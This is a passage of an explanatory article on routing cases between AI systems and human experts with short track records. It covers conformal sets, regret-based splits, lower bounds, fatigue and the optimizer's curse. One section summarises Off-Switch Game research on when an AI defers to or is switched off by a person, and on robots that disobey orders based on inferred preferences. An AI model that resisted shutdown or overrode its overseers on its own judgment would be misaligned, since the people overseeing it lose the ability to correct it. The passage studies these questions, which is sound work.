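The gain is also weak evidence for the value of the spread, because the methods differ in many other ways. The closest test compared training with the weight $\mu - \sigma$ against training with $\mu$ alone, on skin lesions. Overall accuracy was 62.1% with the lower bound and 61.5% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The lower bound helped with poor experts who had answered only two cases in their best class and one in each other class. Those experts were right on 15.2% of the cases they received, compared with 12.6% without it. But a lower bound is a single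 number, and both versions of the router received the variances. No experiment removed the variances, so it remains unclear whether they help.

Strong and colleagues have better evidence for the priors. For a simulated skin expert, an accurate self-assessment helped about as much as 50 test cases. A false claim of expertise in a different class did harm, but the harm faded quickly with more test cases.

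### Letting the router answer "either"

A router can also flag cases where it is unclear who should handle them. One way to do this is conformal prediction, which turns a model's scores into sets of possible answers. Jessica (2024) explains in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* that the set contains the true answer with at least a chosen probability if new cases come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* applies the method to the AI's labels and accepts the AI's answer if the set contains only one label. Fang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, apply it to the router, which can then return a set of decisions instead of always choosing between the AI and the expert.

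A simple version of the method uses 99 past cases that either the AI or the expert got right, but not both. For each case, the router gave the AI and the expert scores that add up to one. The method takes the score of whoever was right in each case, sorts these 99 scores from highest to lowest, and uses the 90th as a cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.35, the set for a new case includes whoever scores at least 0.35. If the expert scores 0.70 and the AI 0.30, the set contains only the expert. If they score 0.55 and 0.45, it contains both.

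In at least 90% of new cases of the same sort, the set will include whoever is right. This is an average over all cases, so the rate can be much lower for some kinds. If a rare kind of scan makes up a tenth of the total, the set could leave out the correct reader on 55% of the rare scans and 5% of the others and still meet the guarantee.

The errors also all fall on cases where the router names a single reader and nobody checks the choice, because a set with both readers can't leave out the right one. A router with a 90% guarantee that answers "either" on 60% of cases can be wrong on a quarter of the rest. Meeting the guarantee doesn't make the sets useful. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) points out that a method could satisfy it without looking at the case, by returning every option 90% of the time and nothing the other 10%.

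A less obvious problem is that these sets cover outcomes rather than accuracies. In the earlier example, the expert is right on 90% of cases and the AI on 80%, with independent errors. Exactly one of them is right on 26 cases per hundred, and the expert is the one who is right on 18 of those, or 69%. A router that knew both accuracies exactly, but couldn't distinguish one case from another, would score every case 0.69 to 0.31. Naming only the expert would fall short of the required 90%, so the router would always return "either", even though deferring to the expert is clearly the better choice. More test cases wouldn't change this. An "either" can therefore mean that the readers' errors are hard to predict rather than that their records are short.

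When the router is uncertain, Fang and Nalisnick's system can abstain or look for a consensus between the AI and the expert. They report safer decisions on tasks ranging from image classification to hate speech detection. An earlier workshop version reported improvements over an ordinary router on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Results like these depend on how many cases the system leaves unanswered, because dropping the hard cases raises accuracy on the rest.

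When the 90% expert and the 80% AI agree on a yes-or-no question, as they do on 74 out of a hundred, the answer is right 97% of the time. If the expert's answer is used for the other 26, the total is 90 correct, the same as deferring every question to the expert. The accuracy gain comes from adding a third reader to decide those 26. If that reader is also right 90% of the time and makes errors independently of the other two, the total rises to about 95.

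### Deciding how many experts to ask

Verma and colleagues use conformal sets to choose how many experts to consult. They assume each case has one best expert and want the set to include that expert at least 90% of the time. The set can be small when one expert stands out and larger when several look similar. The experts in the set then vote.

The simplest version ranks the experts by estimated accuracy and sets the cutoff low enough to include everyone who was right on the calibration cases. This makes the sets of experts too big, because a weak expert who guesses correctly lowers the cutoff. A second version penalises experts with low scores, and it chose close to the right number of experts.

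A test on CIFAR-10 with ten simulated experts compared asking the experts in a conformal set with always asking the five highest-ranked. When only one or two experts were reliable on an image, the conformal sets reached about 90% accuracy, while the fixed group stayed below 80% because the unreliable experts could outvote the reliable ones. With three or more reliable experts, the two approaches did equally well.

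The method needs calibration cases that every expert has answered, which is a lot of work for ten busy radiologists. It also starts from a single estimated accuracy for each expert. The size of the set depends on how well those estimates identified the right experts in the past, so the method can treat an expert with 20 cases the same as one with 2,000 if their estimates match.

### Splitting the cases

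Suppose a hospital's radiologists have read 10,000 scans. The hospital has confirmed that 7,000 readings were right and 500 were wrong, but nobody followed up the other 2,500. The radiologists' accuracy on these scans is between 70% and 95%, and reading more scans with the same gaps in follow-up wouldn't narrow that range. Manski calls this partial identification, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would rule out some values but leave more than one possible.

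Suppose the AI is right on 80% of cases, deferral is free, and the hospital can send any share $\delta$ of cases to the radiologists, from none to all. If the radiologists' true accuracy is 70%, the regret is $0.10\,\delta$. If it is 95%, the regret is $0.15(1-\delta)$. The share that minimizes the maximum regret is 60%, where the two regrets are equal.

| Share sent to radiologists | Regret if they are 70% accurate | Regret if they are 95% accurate | Maximum |
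|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 60% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

*Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* credits Manski with showing that minimax regret leads to such fractional rules when the data leave accuracy uncertain over a range like this one. The split depends on not assigning probabilities within the range. Someone who thought every accuracy from 70% to 95% equally likely would expect 82.5% accuracy and send all the scans to the radiologists.

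When a short record is the only source of uncertainty, using ordinary regret leads to an all-or-nothing decision that a single test case can reverse. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* gives an example in which a treatment has 100 successes, worth +1 each, and 99 failures, worth −1 each, while doing nothing is worth zero. The empirical success rule would treat everyone, but if one success had been a failure, it would treat nobody. Under squared regret, the minimax rule would treat 54% of people, or 46% if that one result changed.

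The share depends on $t$, the observed lead divided by its standard error, and is roughly

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2.46\,t}}.$$

Applied to a radiologist who is right on 85% of test scans and an AI known to be right on 80%, it gives these splits (the normal approximation behind the formula is rough for 20 scans):

| Test record | $t$ | Share sent to the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 0.63 | 82% |
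| 85 of 100 | 1.40 | 97% |
| 170 of 200 | 1.98 | 99% |

Splitting reduces the chance of a very large loss, but it increases the average loss. In another example from the same paper, a treatment has a true benefit of 1, and the decision-maker has one measurement of it with a standard deviation of 1. Deciding only by whether the measurement is positive gives an average regret of 0.16, with a 16% chance of losing the whole benefit. Splitting raises the average regret to 0.21 but leaves only a 1.4% chance of losing more than 95% of the benefit. Splitting is therefore the worse choice for a hospital that simply counts errors.

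A split also helps a router that is still learning. The share in the formula equals the posterior probability that the treatment is better, under the prior that makes the decision hardest. Thompson sampling, a common method for learning while making decisions, also chooses each option with the probability that it is best. A few unlucky early readings would therefore not stop the router from sending cases to a radiologist.

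### Asking twice, unequal treatment and undecided cases

Consulting more people takes more of their time. Verma and colleagues accept that asking a single expert makes sense when each one charges a fee, and recommend their sets for situations where another opinion costs almost nothing. In the consensus example, the third reader prevents about 5.4 errors with 26 extra readings, so each reading is worth paying for if it costs less than 0.21 times as much as an error. At the earlier price of €1,000 for an error, that limit is about €210, well above the €20 price of a reading. An extra reading might not be worthwhile if the readers already have a long queue. Tracking uncertainty can reduce the expense, because the system asks for another opinion only where the first choice is doubtful.

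Splitting can seem unfair because two patients with identical scans may get different readers by lot. In its defense, both patients had the same chance of each reader, and nobody knew which reader was better. Sending everyone to the same reader would also expose everyone to the same mistake. This defense is reasonable when the evidence is balanced or leaves a wide range, but it is weaker for the radiologist who got 17 out of 20 right. Under the uniform prior, this radiologist's expected accuracy is 1.8 points higher than the AI's, yet the hospital would send 18% of patients to the AI. Those patients would get a slightly worse chance of a correct reading, with nothing in return, to make the hospital's total less variable. The expected loss is only about 0.3 correct answers per hundred scans.

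A woman waiting for her mammogram result needs an answer, so a system that abstains still has to pass her scan to someone. If the hospital can afford a second opinion or more testing, it can spend the money on the undecided cases. Otherwise they go to the default, and the router behaves much like one that departs from the default only when the whole confidence interval favours the expert or the AI.

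## Whether caution belongs in the estimate or in the costs

Two hospitals can agree that a radiologist read 17 of 20 test scans correctly, that the AI is right on 80% of such scans and that a reading costs €20, and still route the scans differently. One compares the AI with the radiologist's observed accuracy of 0.85 and sends the scans to the radiologist. The other uses the lower bound of 0.64 and leaves them to the AI. The second hospital may be worried about relying on a poor reader, or its radiologists may be overworked. It can account for either concern by using a low figure for the radiologist's accuracy, or by keeping the best estimate and adjusting the costs instead.

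### What each mistake costs

Over-deferral takes up expert time, lengthens the queue and tires the readers. It also produces worse answers wherever the AI is more accurate. Suppose the radiologist's true accuracy is 75%. Deferring 100 scans then adds five errors and €2,000 in fees. At €1,000 per error, the fees are equivalent to two more errors, so the regret is seven errors.

If the radiologist's true accuracy is 85%, failing to defer the same 100 scans adds five errors but saves the €2,000, which is worth two errors, so the regret is three errors. The ideal rule already treats over-deferral and under-deferral differently because it includes the cost of deferral.

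Errors from under-deferral often fall on the hardest cases. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of router on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the routers deferred 10% of all cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. A hospital that cuts deferral would probably leave many more of these with the AI, although the average over all X-rays would barely change.

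### The charge hidden in a lower bound

Write $\hat a_E$ for the expert's observed accuracy over $n$ test cases. With the simplest 95% interval, a router that uses the lower bound defers if

$$\hat a_E - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat a_E(1-\hat a_E)}{n}} - a_M > c.$$

Moving the square-root term to the other side gives

$$\hat a_E - a_M > c + 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat a_E(1-\hat a_E)}{n}}.$$

This is the point-estimate rule with an extra charge on deferral. For an expert who scored 85%, the charge is:

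| Test cases | Extra charge | At €1,000 per error | Extra charge with the Wilson bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.156 | €156 | 0.210 |
| 200 | 0.049 | €49 | 0.056 |
| 2,000 | 0.016 | €16 | 0.016 |

The costs of deferring to a radiologist do not fall as the radiologist's test record grows. The fee is €20 after 20 test scans and still €20 after 2,000, and the queue is just as long. If a hospital uses a lower bound on its radiologists' accuracy because they are short of time, it will send them more scans as their test records grow, even though they have no more time than before.

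The amount that the lower bound subtracts from an expert's estimated accuracy also depends on how hard the cases are. With 200 test cases, it is 0.07 for an expert who is right half the time and 0.03 for one who is right 95% of the time. The lower bound therefore discourages deferral most on cases that experts find difficult, and the AI may need help with many of those cases too.

Using a lower bound on the AI's accuracy, as in certification, has the same effect as subsidizing deferral to the radiologist. If the AI got 80 out of 100 cases right, the lower bound is about 0.08 below its observed accuracy, which equals a subsidy of four times the radiologist's fee.

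### When a bound is the right rule

There is one kind of cost for which a lower bound gives exactly the right decision. Suppose that wrongly deferring carries a fixed penalty $L$ and wrongly keeping the case with the AI carries a fixed penalty $K$, however large or small the gap in accuracy. Let $p$ be the posterior probability that the expert is not worth deferring to, meaning that $a_E < a_M + c$. Deferring has an expected penalty of $Lp$ and keeping the case has one of $K(1-p)$, so the router should defer if

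$$p < \frac{K}{K+L}.$$

If $L$ is 19 times $K$, the right side is 1/20, and the router should defer only when it is at least 95% sure that the expert is worth it. This is the same as requiring the 5% lower credible bound, the figure that the expert's accuracy exceeds with 95% posterior probability, to be above $a_M + c$. (The lower end of a two-sided 95% interval leaves out only 2.5% on the low side, which corresponds to 39 to 1.)

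*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) derives the same rule for a bet with fixed payoffs. Someone who would lose €19 or win €1 should bet only if the chance of losing is below 5%.

Under a uniform prior, the radiologist with 17 out of 20 has a 37% probability of being worse than the AI. If deferring itself carries no penalty and the penalties for errors are fixed, the hospital should defer unless wrongly deferring is more than about 1.7 times as bad as wrongly keeping the scan. A hospital that insists on the 95% bound acts as if wrongly deferring were 19 times as bad, even if it has never considered the ratio. Tetenov's ratio of 102, in the comparison of treatment rules, is higher because it is based on each rule's worst case and on regret that grows with the gap.

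Some penalties are fixed. For example, a contract might fine a hospital the same amount whenever an audit finds that it chose the less accurate reader, regardless of the difference in accuracy. Harm to patients, however, grows with that difference.

### Penalties that grow with the gap

If the harm is proportional to the gap but still counts for more in one direction, the right figure is an expectile. The expectile at level $\alpha$ is the value $t$ that satisfies

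$$(1-\alpha)\,E[(t-a_E)^+] = \alpha\,E[(a_E-t)^+],$$

where $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative values with zero. The left side is the average shortfall of the expert's accuracy below $t$, and the right side is the average excess above it, each with its own weight. At $\alpha = 1/2$ the weights are equal and the expectile is the mean. At $\alpha = 0.05$ each point of shortfall counts 19 times as much as a point of excess.

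Ehm and colleagues illustrate this with an investor who pays 50% tax on profits and can't deduct losses. A euro of loss then counts twice as much as a euro of profit, so the investor should go ahead only if the expectile at level 1/3 exceeds the price.

For the radiologist with 17 out of 20 and a uniform prior, the four possibilities are:

| Weight on wrongly deferring | Penalty | Figure to compare with $a_M + c$ | Value |
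|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Grows with the gap | Mean | 0.818 |
| Equal | Fixed | Median | 0.828 |
| 19 times | Grows with the gap | 5% expectile | 0.715 |
| 19 times | Fixed | 5% lower bound | 0.671 |

Suppose deferral is free and the AI is right on 70% of the scans. The radiologist has an 8.6% chance of being less accurate than the AI. That is above 5%, so the rule based on the 5% lower bound leaves the scans with the AI. The expectile rule multiplies the radiologist's average shortfall by 19 and compares the result with the average excess. The shortfall is about 0.4 correct answers per hundred scans, or about 8 after multiplying, and the excess is about 12, so this rule defers to the radiologist.

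Both the expectile and the lower bound move towards the mean as the record grows. That makes sense for a penalty that applies only to wrong decisions, because better evidence makes them rarer, but not for a fee or a queue, which the hospital has to bear even when deferring was right.

The ratio itself still needs justification. A missed cancer harms the patient equally whether a radiologist or the AI missed it, so patient harm alone gives no reason to weight the two routing mistakes differently. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) recommends that anyone who asks for a single figure should either state the loss in advance or name the feature they want, such as the mean or a particular quantile. The paper is about forecasting, but its advice would also help a hospital that asks its analysts for a "conservative estimate" of a radiologist's accuracy.

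### Misses and false alarms

People sometimes ask for caution because one type of error is much worse than another. A bound on overall accuracy handles this poorly because it weights both types equally.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, gave each type its own cost. Their simulated fraud analysts reviewed suspicious applications for bank accounts. In the main setting, wrongly rejecting an honest customer cost 0.057 times as much as accepting a fraudster, so one missed fraud was as bad as about 17.5 false alarms. They also tried ratios five times lower and five times higher, with a new team of analysts for each. The table applies the main ratio to all three teams, with costs in units of one missed fraud:

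| Team | False alarms per 100 alerts | Missed frauds per 100 alerts | Accuracy | Cost per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30.2 | 0.3 | 69.5% | 2.0 |
| B | 25.0 | 1.9 | 73.1% | 3.3 |
| C | 16.9 | 5.6 | 77.5% | 6.6 |

The most accurate team's mistakes cost more than three times as much as the least accurate team's, so ranking the teams by accuracy puts them in the wrong order. Ranking them by lower bounds on accuracy would give the same order if their test records were equally long. Alves and colleagues avoid this by weighting each training example's loss by the cost of getting that example wrong, both for the AI and for the model that predicts when an analyst will be right.

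### Workload limits

When a limit on expert time determines $c$, $c$ can change from day to day. Suppose the radiologists can read 30 scans today. They should read the 30 with the largest expected gain from deferral. If the 30th has a gain of 0.04, the limit has the same effect as setting $c$ to 0.04. If one of the radiologists is ill and the limit falls to 15, $c$ rises to the gain on the 15th scan, perhaps 0.09. The radiologists' test records haven't changed, so a lower bound on their accuracy wouldn't reflect the absence.

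For this reason, Alves and colleagues object to fixing the charge during training. Their method takes each analyst's capacity for the current batch as an input, estimates how likely each analyst is to be right on each case, and looks for the best assignment for the whole batch. Deciding case by case could send every case to one analyst if that analyst were always the most accurate. In tests with nine simulated analysts, the method cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average across their scenarios.

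*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) sets upper and lower limits on the share of cases that the human handles. During training, a multiplier that penalizes deferral rises while the router defers more cases than the upper limit allows. A second multiplier rewards deferral while the router defers fewer cases than the lower limit requires.

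### How deferral changes the expert

The ideal rule treats the expert's accuracy as a fixed property of each kind of case. In practice, that accuracy can depend on how many cases the router sends to the expert and which ones.

In Zhang and colleagues' model, an expert's accuracy depends on how many cases they have already handled in the session. Accuracy rises during a short warm-up, then falls along an S-shaped curve. With one of the example settings, an expert in a 100-case session would start at 90% accuracy, reach 100% after five cases, be halfway through the decline after about 38, and level off near 70%. Only deferred cases cause fatigue, and the expert starts fresh in the next session. The router receives the case and the number of cases deferred so far, and learns by trial and error when to use the expert.

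Zhang and colleagues compared their method with four that assume constant expert accuracy, using photographs in 100 categories. They scored each method by the system's accuracy, averaged over different shares of cases deferred to experts. When the experts barely tired, Zhang's method beat the best alternative by about 2.5 points. The lead was 4.6 points with normal fatigue and 4.2 with rapid fatigue, even though the router had not trained on those specific patterns. The experts were all simulated, and every case tired them equally, which is unlikely with real scans.

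There is some evidence for the curves. Zhang and colleagues cite a 1997 study of mammogram reading in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. If overall accuracy fell linearly by the same amount, each reading would lower it by 0.12 percentage points. One extra reading with 50 more to come would then cause about 0.06 additional errors, which would cost three times the €20 fee. An extra reading at the end of the session would cause none. A router should therefore be selective early in the session, before the expert shows any sign of tiredness.

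The mix of deferred cases can also affect the expert. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people recruited online to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. In one group, half of the galaxies were smooth. In the other two, 90% and 10% were smooth, to imitate a router that mostly defers one class. The researchers told participants neither the mix nor whether their answers were right.

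The balanced group was right on 75% of the images, and the other two groups on 65% and 66%. The imbalanced groups scored lower because people did worse on whichever class they saw most. Those who saw mainly smooth galaxies classified 62% of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72% in the balanced group, but they got 86% of the other images right. If both classes had counted equally, the three groups would have been about equally accurate.

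Accuracy stayed about the same from start to finish, so fatigue doesn't explain the result. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people distrust long runs of the same answer, like students who see "B" come up five times in a row. In the imbalanced groups, the longer someone had been giving the same answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched. The evidence for this explanation is exploratory, and trained experts may react differently. Earlier studies of baggage and cancer screening found the opposite pattern, in which people tended to miss whichever target was rare.

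An expert's accuracy on a balanced test may not match their accuracy on the cases a router sends. A longer balanced test would make the lower bound less cautious but would not change the ten-point drop. The hospital could include the expected drop in its estimate, warn the readers about the mix of cases, or change the mix.

### Who should be the default

If the hospital has put every relevant cost into the rule, the router can always choose the option with the lower expected cost, and it needs a default only for exact ties. A default matters more when some costs are missing or nobody trusts the estimates.

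Accountability is a common reason to make the human the default. A doctor who signs a report can explain it to the patient and answer to a regulator. But a default protects accountability only while the evidence is inconclusive. Once the AI has a long enough record of being better, the same rule sends the cases to the AI, and doctors no longer sign those reports. A hospital that values the signature as much as avoiding one error per hundred scans should subtract 0.01 from the cost of deferral. If it thinks that some reports must always have a doctor's signature, it should require one regardless of who is more accurate.

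The value of being able to correct the AI is harder to quantify case by case. Staff need enough practice to notice when the AI is going wrong, and enough time and authority to take over. Deferring a minimum share of cases to them, like the lower limit in Zhang and colleagues' method, could help preserve this ability even when the AI is more accurate on every case. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a stricter approach for AI agents by giving them several separate utilities in strict order of priority, so that no improvement in the task can compensate for disabling the off switch.

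Deferring to humans by default also has risks. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a machine that always does what people ask may be unsafe, but that machines can also be wrong when they refuse.

### Deferring to a fallible human

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI has reason to let a person overrule it. The AI's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the AI off. Switching off has a value of zero.

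Suppose the AI estimates that its action has an 80% chance of being worth 3 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −2. Acting immediately is worth $0.8 \times 3 - 0.2 \times 2 = 2.0$ on average. Waiting for someone who always decides correctly is worth 2.4, because that person blocks the harmful action and allows the good one. So the AI should wait, even though it is fairly confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person is never worse than acting, and is strictly better if the action could either help or harm.

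With a fallible person, the answer depends on how uncertain the AI is. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting is worth $2.4 - 2.8e$, so the AI should wait only if $e$ is below about 14%. If the AI is 95% sure that the action is good, the limit falls to about 3%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general version for an AI whose belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The gain from waiting is

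$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C),$$

where $U$ is the action's true value, $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows it, $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$, and $C$ is the event that the person overrides the AI's best guess. The first term is large when the AI is uncertain and the person's decisions respond closely to the true value. The second is what the AI would expect to lose if the overrides were random. Their example of a person who should not get the decision is a toddler alone in a self-driving car.

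This suggests that making an AI less certain than the evidence justifies is an easy way to make it defer more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this and found that the AI became more willing to wait, but after a point the system became less useful. The system was most valuable when the AI's uncertainty matched the evidence, and a mismatch reduced its value more when the AI had more actions to choose from. Exaggerating uncertainty therefore has a downside, as it does when a hospital uses a low bound for a radiologist's accuracy.

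Unlike in routing scans, the person in the game is judging what they themselves want, which the AI can't observe directly. The result also depends on what each side knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI with private information may have reason not to wait even for a perfectly rational person, although it can always defer if that person is also fully informed. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the original result applies only to an AI that is already trying to serve the person, and making an AI do that is an unsolved problem.

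*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and infers from them what the person wants. If its model of the person is right, a robot that acts on the posterior mean of the person's preferences does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. If the person sometimes gives bad orders, it does better, but it must sometimes disobey to do so. This again supports acting on the best single estimate, provided the model is right.

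In their simulations, the person's preferences depended on ten features of each action. A robot disobeyed too often if its model left out some of these features, and it could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. If the model instead included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. The posterior mean was also sensitive to errors in the robot's belief about how reliable the person was. A simpler estimate, the preferences that best explain the person's orders, led to the same actions whatever reliability the robot assumed.

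Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should lean towards obedience until their models are better, and they propose a way to detect a bad model. The robot obeys every order during a trial period and checks how often its own estimate would have led it to follow the first order it received. If the robot uses the simpler estimate and its model is complete, the answer should be almost always. If the answer is much lower, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. With a trial of ten orders, a robot that made this check did better than one that didn't when features were missing from the model, and equally well when none were.

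## Choosing among many experts with short track records

So far the router has mostly compared one expert with one AI. A hospital with ten radiologists also has to decide which of them should read the scan. If it picks the radiologist with the best test score and defers when that score is above the AI's accuracy, over-deferral becomes much more likely, because the best of ten scores is usually partly due to luck.

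### The best of ten scores

Suppose ten radiologists are each right on 80% of a type of scan and the AI is right on 85%. Even with no penalty for deferral, the AI should read every scan. The hospital doesn't know how accurate the radiologists are, so it tests each of them on 20 scans. Their scores will average about 80%, but the expected highest score is 93%. There is a 90% chance that at least one radiologist gets 18 or more right and appears better than the AI. The router then defers to that radiologist, which adds an average of five errors per hundred deferred scans.

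| Radiologists tested | Average score of the best | Chance that the best appears better than the AI | Errors added per 100 scans, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 21% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 85% | 37% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 90% | 68% | 3.4 |
| 10 | 93% | 90% | 4.5 |
| 30 | 96% | 99.9% | 5.0 |

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proved that this happens even when every estimate is unbiased. The proof is short. Call the expert with the highest score $w$ and the truly best expert $b$. Expert $w$ scored at least as high as $b$ and is truly no better than $b$, so

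$$\hat a_w - a_w \ge \hat a_b - a_b.$$

The right side averages zero, because nobody selected $b$ for a high score. The left side, the amount by which the winner's score exceeds the winner's true accuracy, therefore averages zero or more.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces figures for equally good options with normally distributed errors. On average, the highest estimate is too high by 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the figure at about two for 30 options. If ten radiologists are each 80% accurate, their scores on a 20-scan test have a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points, so the best score would be about 13.8 points too high on average. The exact figure is 12.6, because no one can score above 100%.

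Auctions have a similar problem because the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the prize most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites experiments in which groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made some of the predicted profit.

The optimizer's curse is strongest when the options are equally good, and it fades slowly as they move apart. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. Three radiologists who are right on 71%, 80% and 89% of scans are about one standard deviation apart on a 20-scan test, so the winner's score would still be roughly five percentage points too high on average.

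If all the radiologists read the same 20 scans, an easy set raises all their scores. Shared errors like this weaken the curse because they don't change how the radiologists rank. They can still mislead a router that compares the top-scoring radiologist with an AI tested on different scans, so it helps to test the AI on the same scans.

The inflated score matters mainly for the decision to defer. In the hospital above, all ten radiologists are equally good, so it makes no difference which one the router picks. The harm comes from wrongly concluding that the top scorer is more accurate than the AI. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomised experiments with several options, similarly concludes that the best correction depends on whether the aim is an accurate estimate or low regret.

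### Correcting the winner's score

Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian estimates, which in this setting means shrinking each score towards the group average. Suppose the radiologists' true accuracies have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. With a Beta prior, an expert who scores $\hat a$ on $n$ cases gets the estimate

$$\frac{n\hat a + m\mu}{n+m}, \qquad m = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\tau^2}-1.$$

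Here $m$ is the weight given to the group average, measured as a number of earlier cases. If the prior is right, the curse disappears, because each expert's posterior mean is already their expected accuracy given the data, and choosing the expert with the highest posterior mean doesn't change that.

The true spread, $\tau$, is hard to estimate. With an average of 80% and a true spread of 5 points, $m$ is 63, and a radiologist who scores 19 out of 20 has an estimated accuracy of 0.836, below the AI's 0.85. With a true spread of 10 points, $m$ is 15 and the estimate is 0.886, so the router defers to the radiologist. The hospital can try to infer the true spread from the standard deviation of the scores, which would typically be 8.9 points if the radiologists were identical, 10.2 if the true spread were 5 points, and 13.2 if it were 10. But a standard deviation calculated from ten scores is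 typically off by about a quarter, so ten radiologists are too few to distinguish a true spread of 5 points from no spread at all.

Shrinkage has worked better with larger samples. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon, 2019) developed shrinkage estimates for experiments with many treatment groups. These estimates had lower squared error than each group's separate average, and their confidence intervals kept their stated coverage in most reasonable scenarios.

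Another remedy is to keep the lower bound but make it stricter, because ten experts have ten chances to pass by luck. Suppose each is exactly as accurate as the AI, at 85%. To pass a 20-case test under a one-sided 95% bound, an expert needs a perfect score. Each has a 4% chance of getting one, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is 33%. Dividing the 5% error rate allowed for each expert by ten, as Shen does with thresholds, brings the chance that any of them passes by luck back below 5%. But then even 20 out of 20 isn't enough. An expert with no errors would need 33 cases to pass, and one who keeps scoring 90% would need about 339, compared with 138 without the correction.

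The hospital can also retest the winner on fresh scans and ignore the first score. The new scans played no part in choosing the radiologist, so the second score is unbiased. In the original example, the chance of deferring falls from 90% to 19% if the winner has to beat the AI again on 20 new scans. The retest adds only 20 readings to the first 200.

The next table compares these rules in two hospitals, both with an AI that is right on 85% of scans. In one, all ten radiologists are right on 80%. In the other, nine are right on 80% and one is right on 95%. The figures are the average change in correct answers per hundred scans, compared with never deferring.

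| Rule for deferring to the top scorer | All at 80% | One at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.85 | −4.5 | +4.9 |
| Score above 0.85, then again on 20 fresh scans | −0.9 | +5.7 |
| One-sided 95% lower bound above 0.85 | −0.5 | +3.0 |
| The same bound, corrected for ten experts | 0 | 0 |
| Shrunken estimate above 0.85, using the group's true mean and spread | 0 | +3.0 |

Retesting does best in the second hospital and loses little in the first. Shrinkage does less well in the second hospital because its formula assumes that accuracies vary smoothly around the average, so it pulls the one outstanding radiologist's estimated accuracy too far down. The corrected bound never defers in either hospital, so it avoids every mistaken deferral in the first but misses a ten-point improvement in the second.

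Retesting still needs new scans with known answers, and a good radiologist can fail by bad luck. A radiologist who reads 90% of scans correctly would score below 18 out of 20 about a third of the time. A longer retest reduces both kinds of mistake.

### Records of different lengths

When every expert has answered the same number of cases, neither lower confidence bounds nor shrinkage changes the ranking. An expert with 19 out of 20 correct has a higher lower bound than one with 18 at any confidence level, and shrinkage moves both scores the same fraction of the way to the average. These corrections only affect whether the top-ranked expert also beats the AI.

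When track records differ in length, ranking experts by the 95% Wilson lower bound can give a different order from ranking them by raw score. Suppose five radiologists have read 20 test scans each and five have read 200 each, and all ten have a true accuracy of 80%. A radiologist with a short record has the highest raw score about 89% of the time, because scores from short records vary more. Under the Wilson ranking, a radiologist with a short record comes first only about 13% of the time.

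*Decision System Engineering* describes the same effect in hiring and admissions, where a cutoff on raw scores lets in too many people from the group with noisier scores, and the people it lets in from that group are weaker. A Bayesian evaluator reverses this effect.

Shrinkage and lower bounds both penalize a high scorer for a short record, but they treat low scorers differently. Suppose two radiologists both scored 70%, one on 20 scans and the other on 200, in a group with a mean of 80% and a spread of 5 points. Shrinkage ranks the one with the short record higher, at 78% against 72%, because that radiologist is more likely to have ordinary accuracy for the group and to have scored low by chance. Lower bounds rank the same radiologist much lower, at 48% against 63%.

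Ben-Haim questions where the probabilities for the Bayesian remedy would come from and suggests that the decision-maker instead set a minimum acceptable value and pick the option whose estimate can be off by the most while its true value still meets that minimum. Suppose the allowance for error is proportional to the standard error. If the minimum is 80%, a radiologist with 170 correct out of 200 is preferred to one with 18 out of 20, because their estimated accuracies are 2.0 and 1.5 standard errors above the minimum, respectively. If the minimum is 84%, the radiologist with 18 out of 20 is preferred, by 0.9 standard errors to 0.4. With normally distributed errors, this rule picks whoever is most likely to meet the minimum. It does not account for how far above the minimum they might be, so it suits a fixed penalty for missing the minimum rather than one that grows with the shortfall.

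### Pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules

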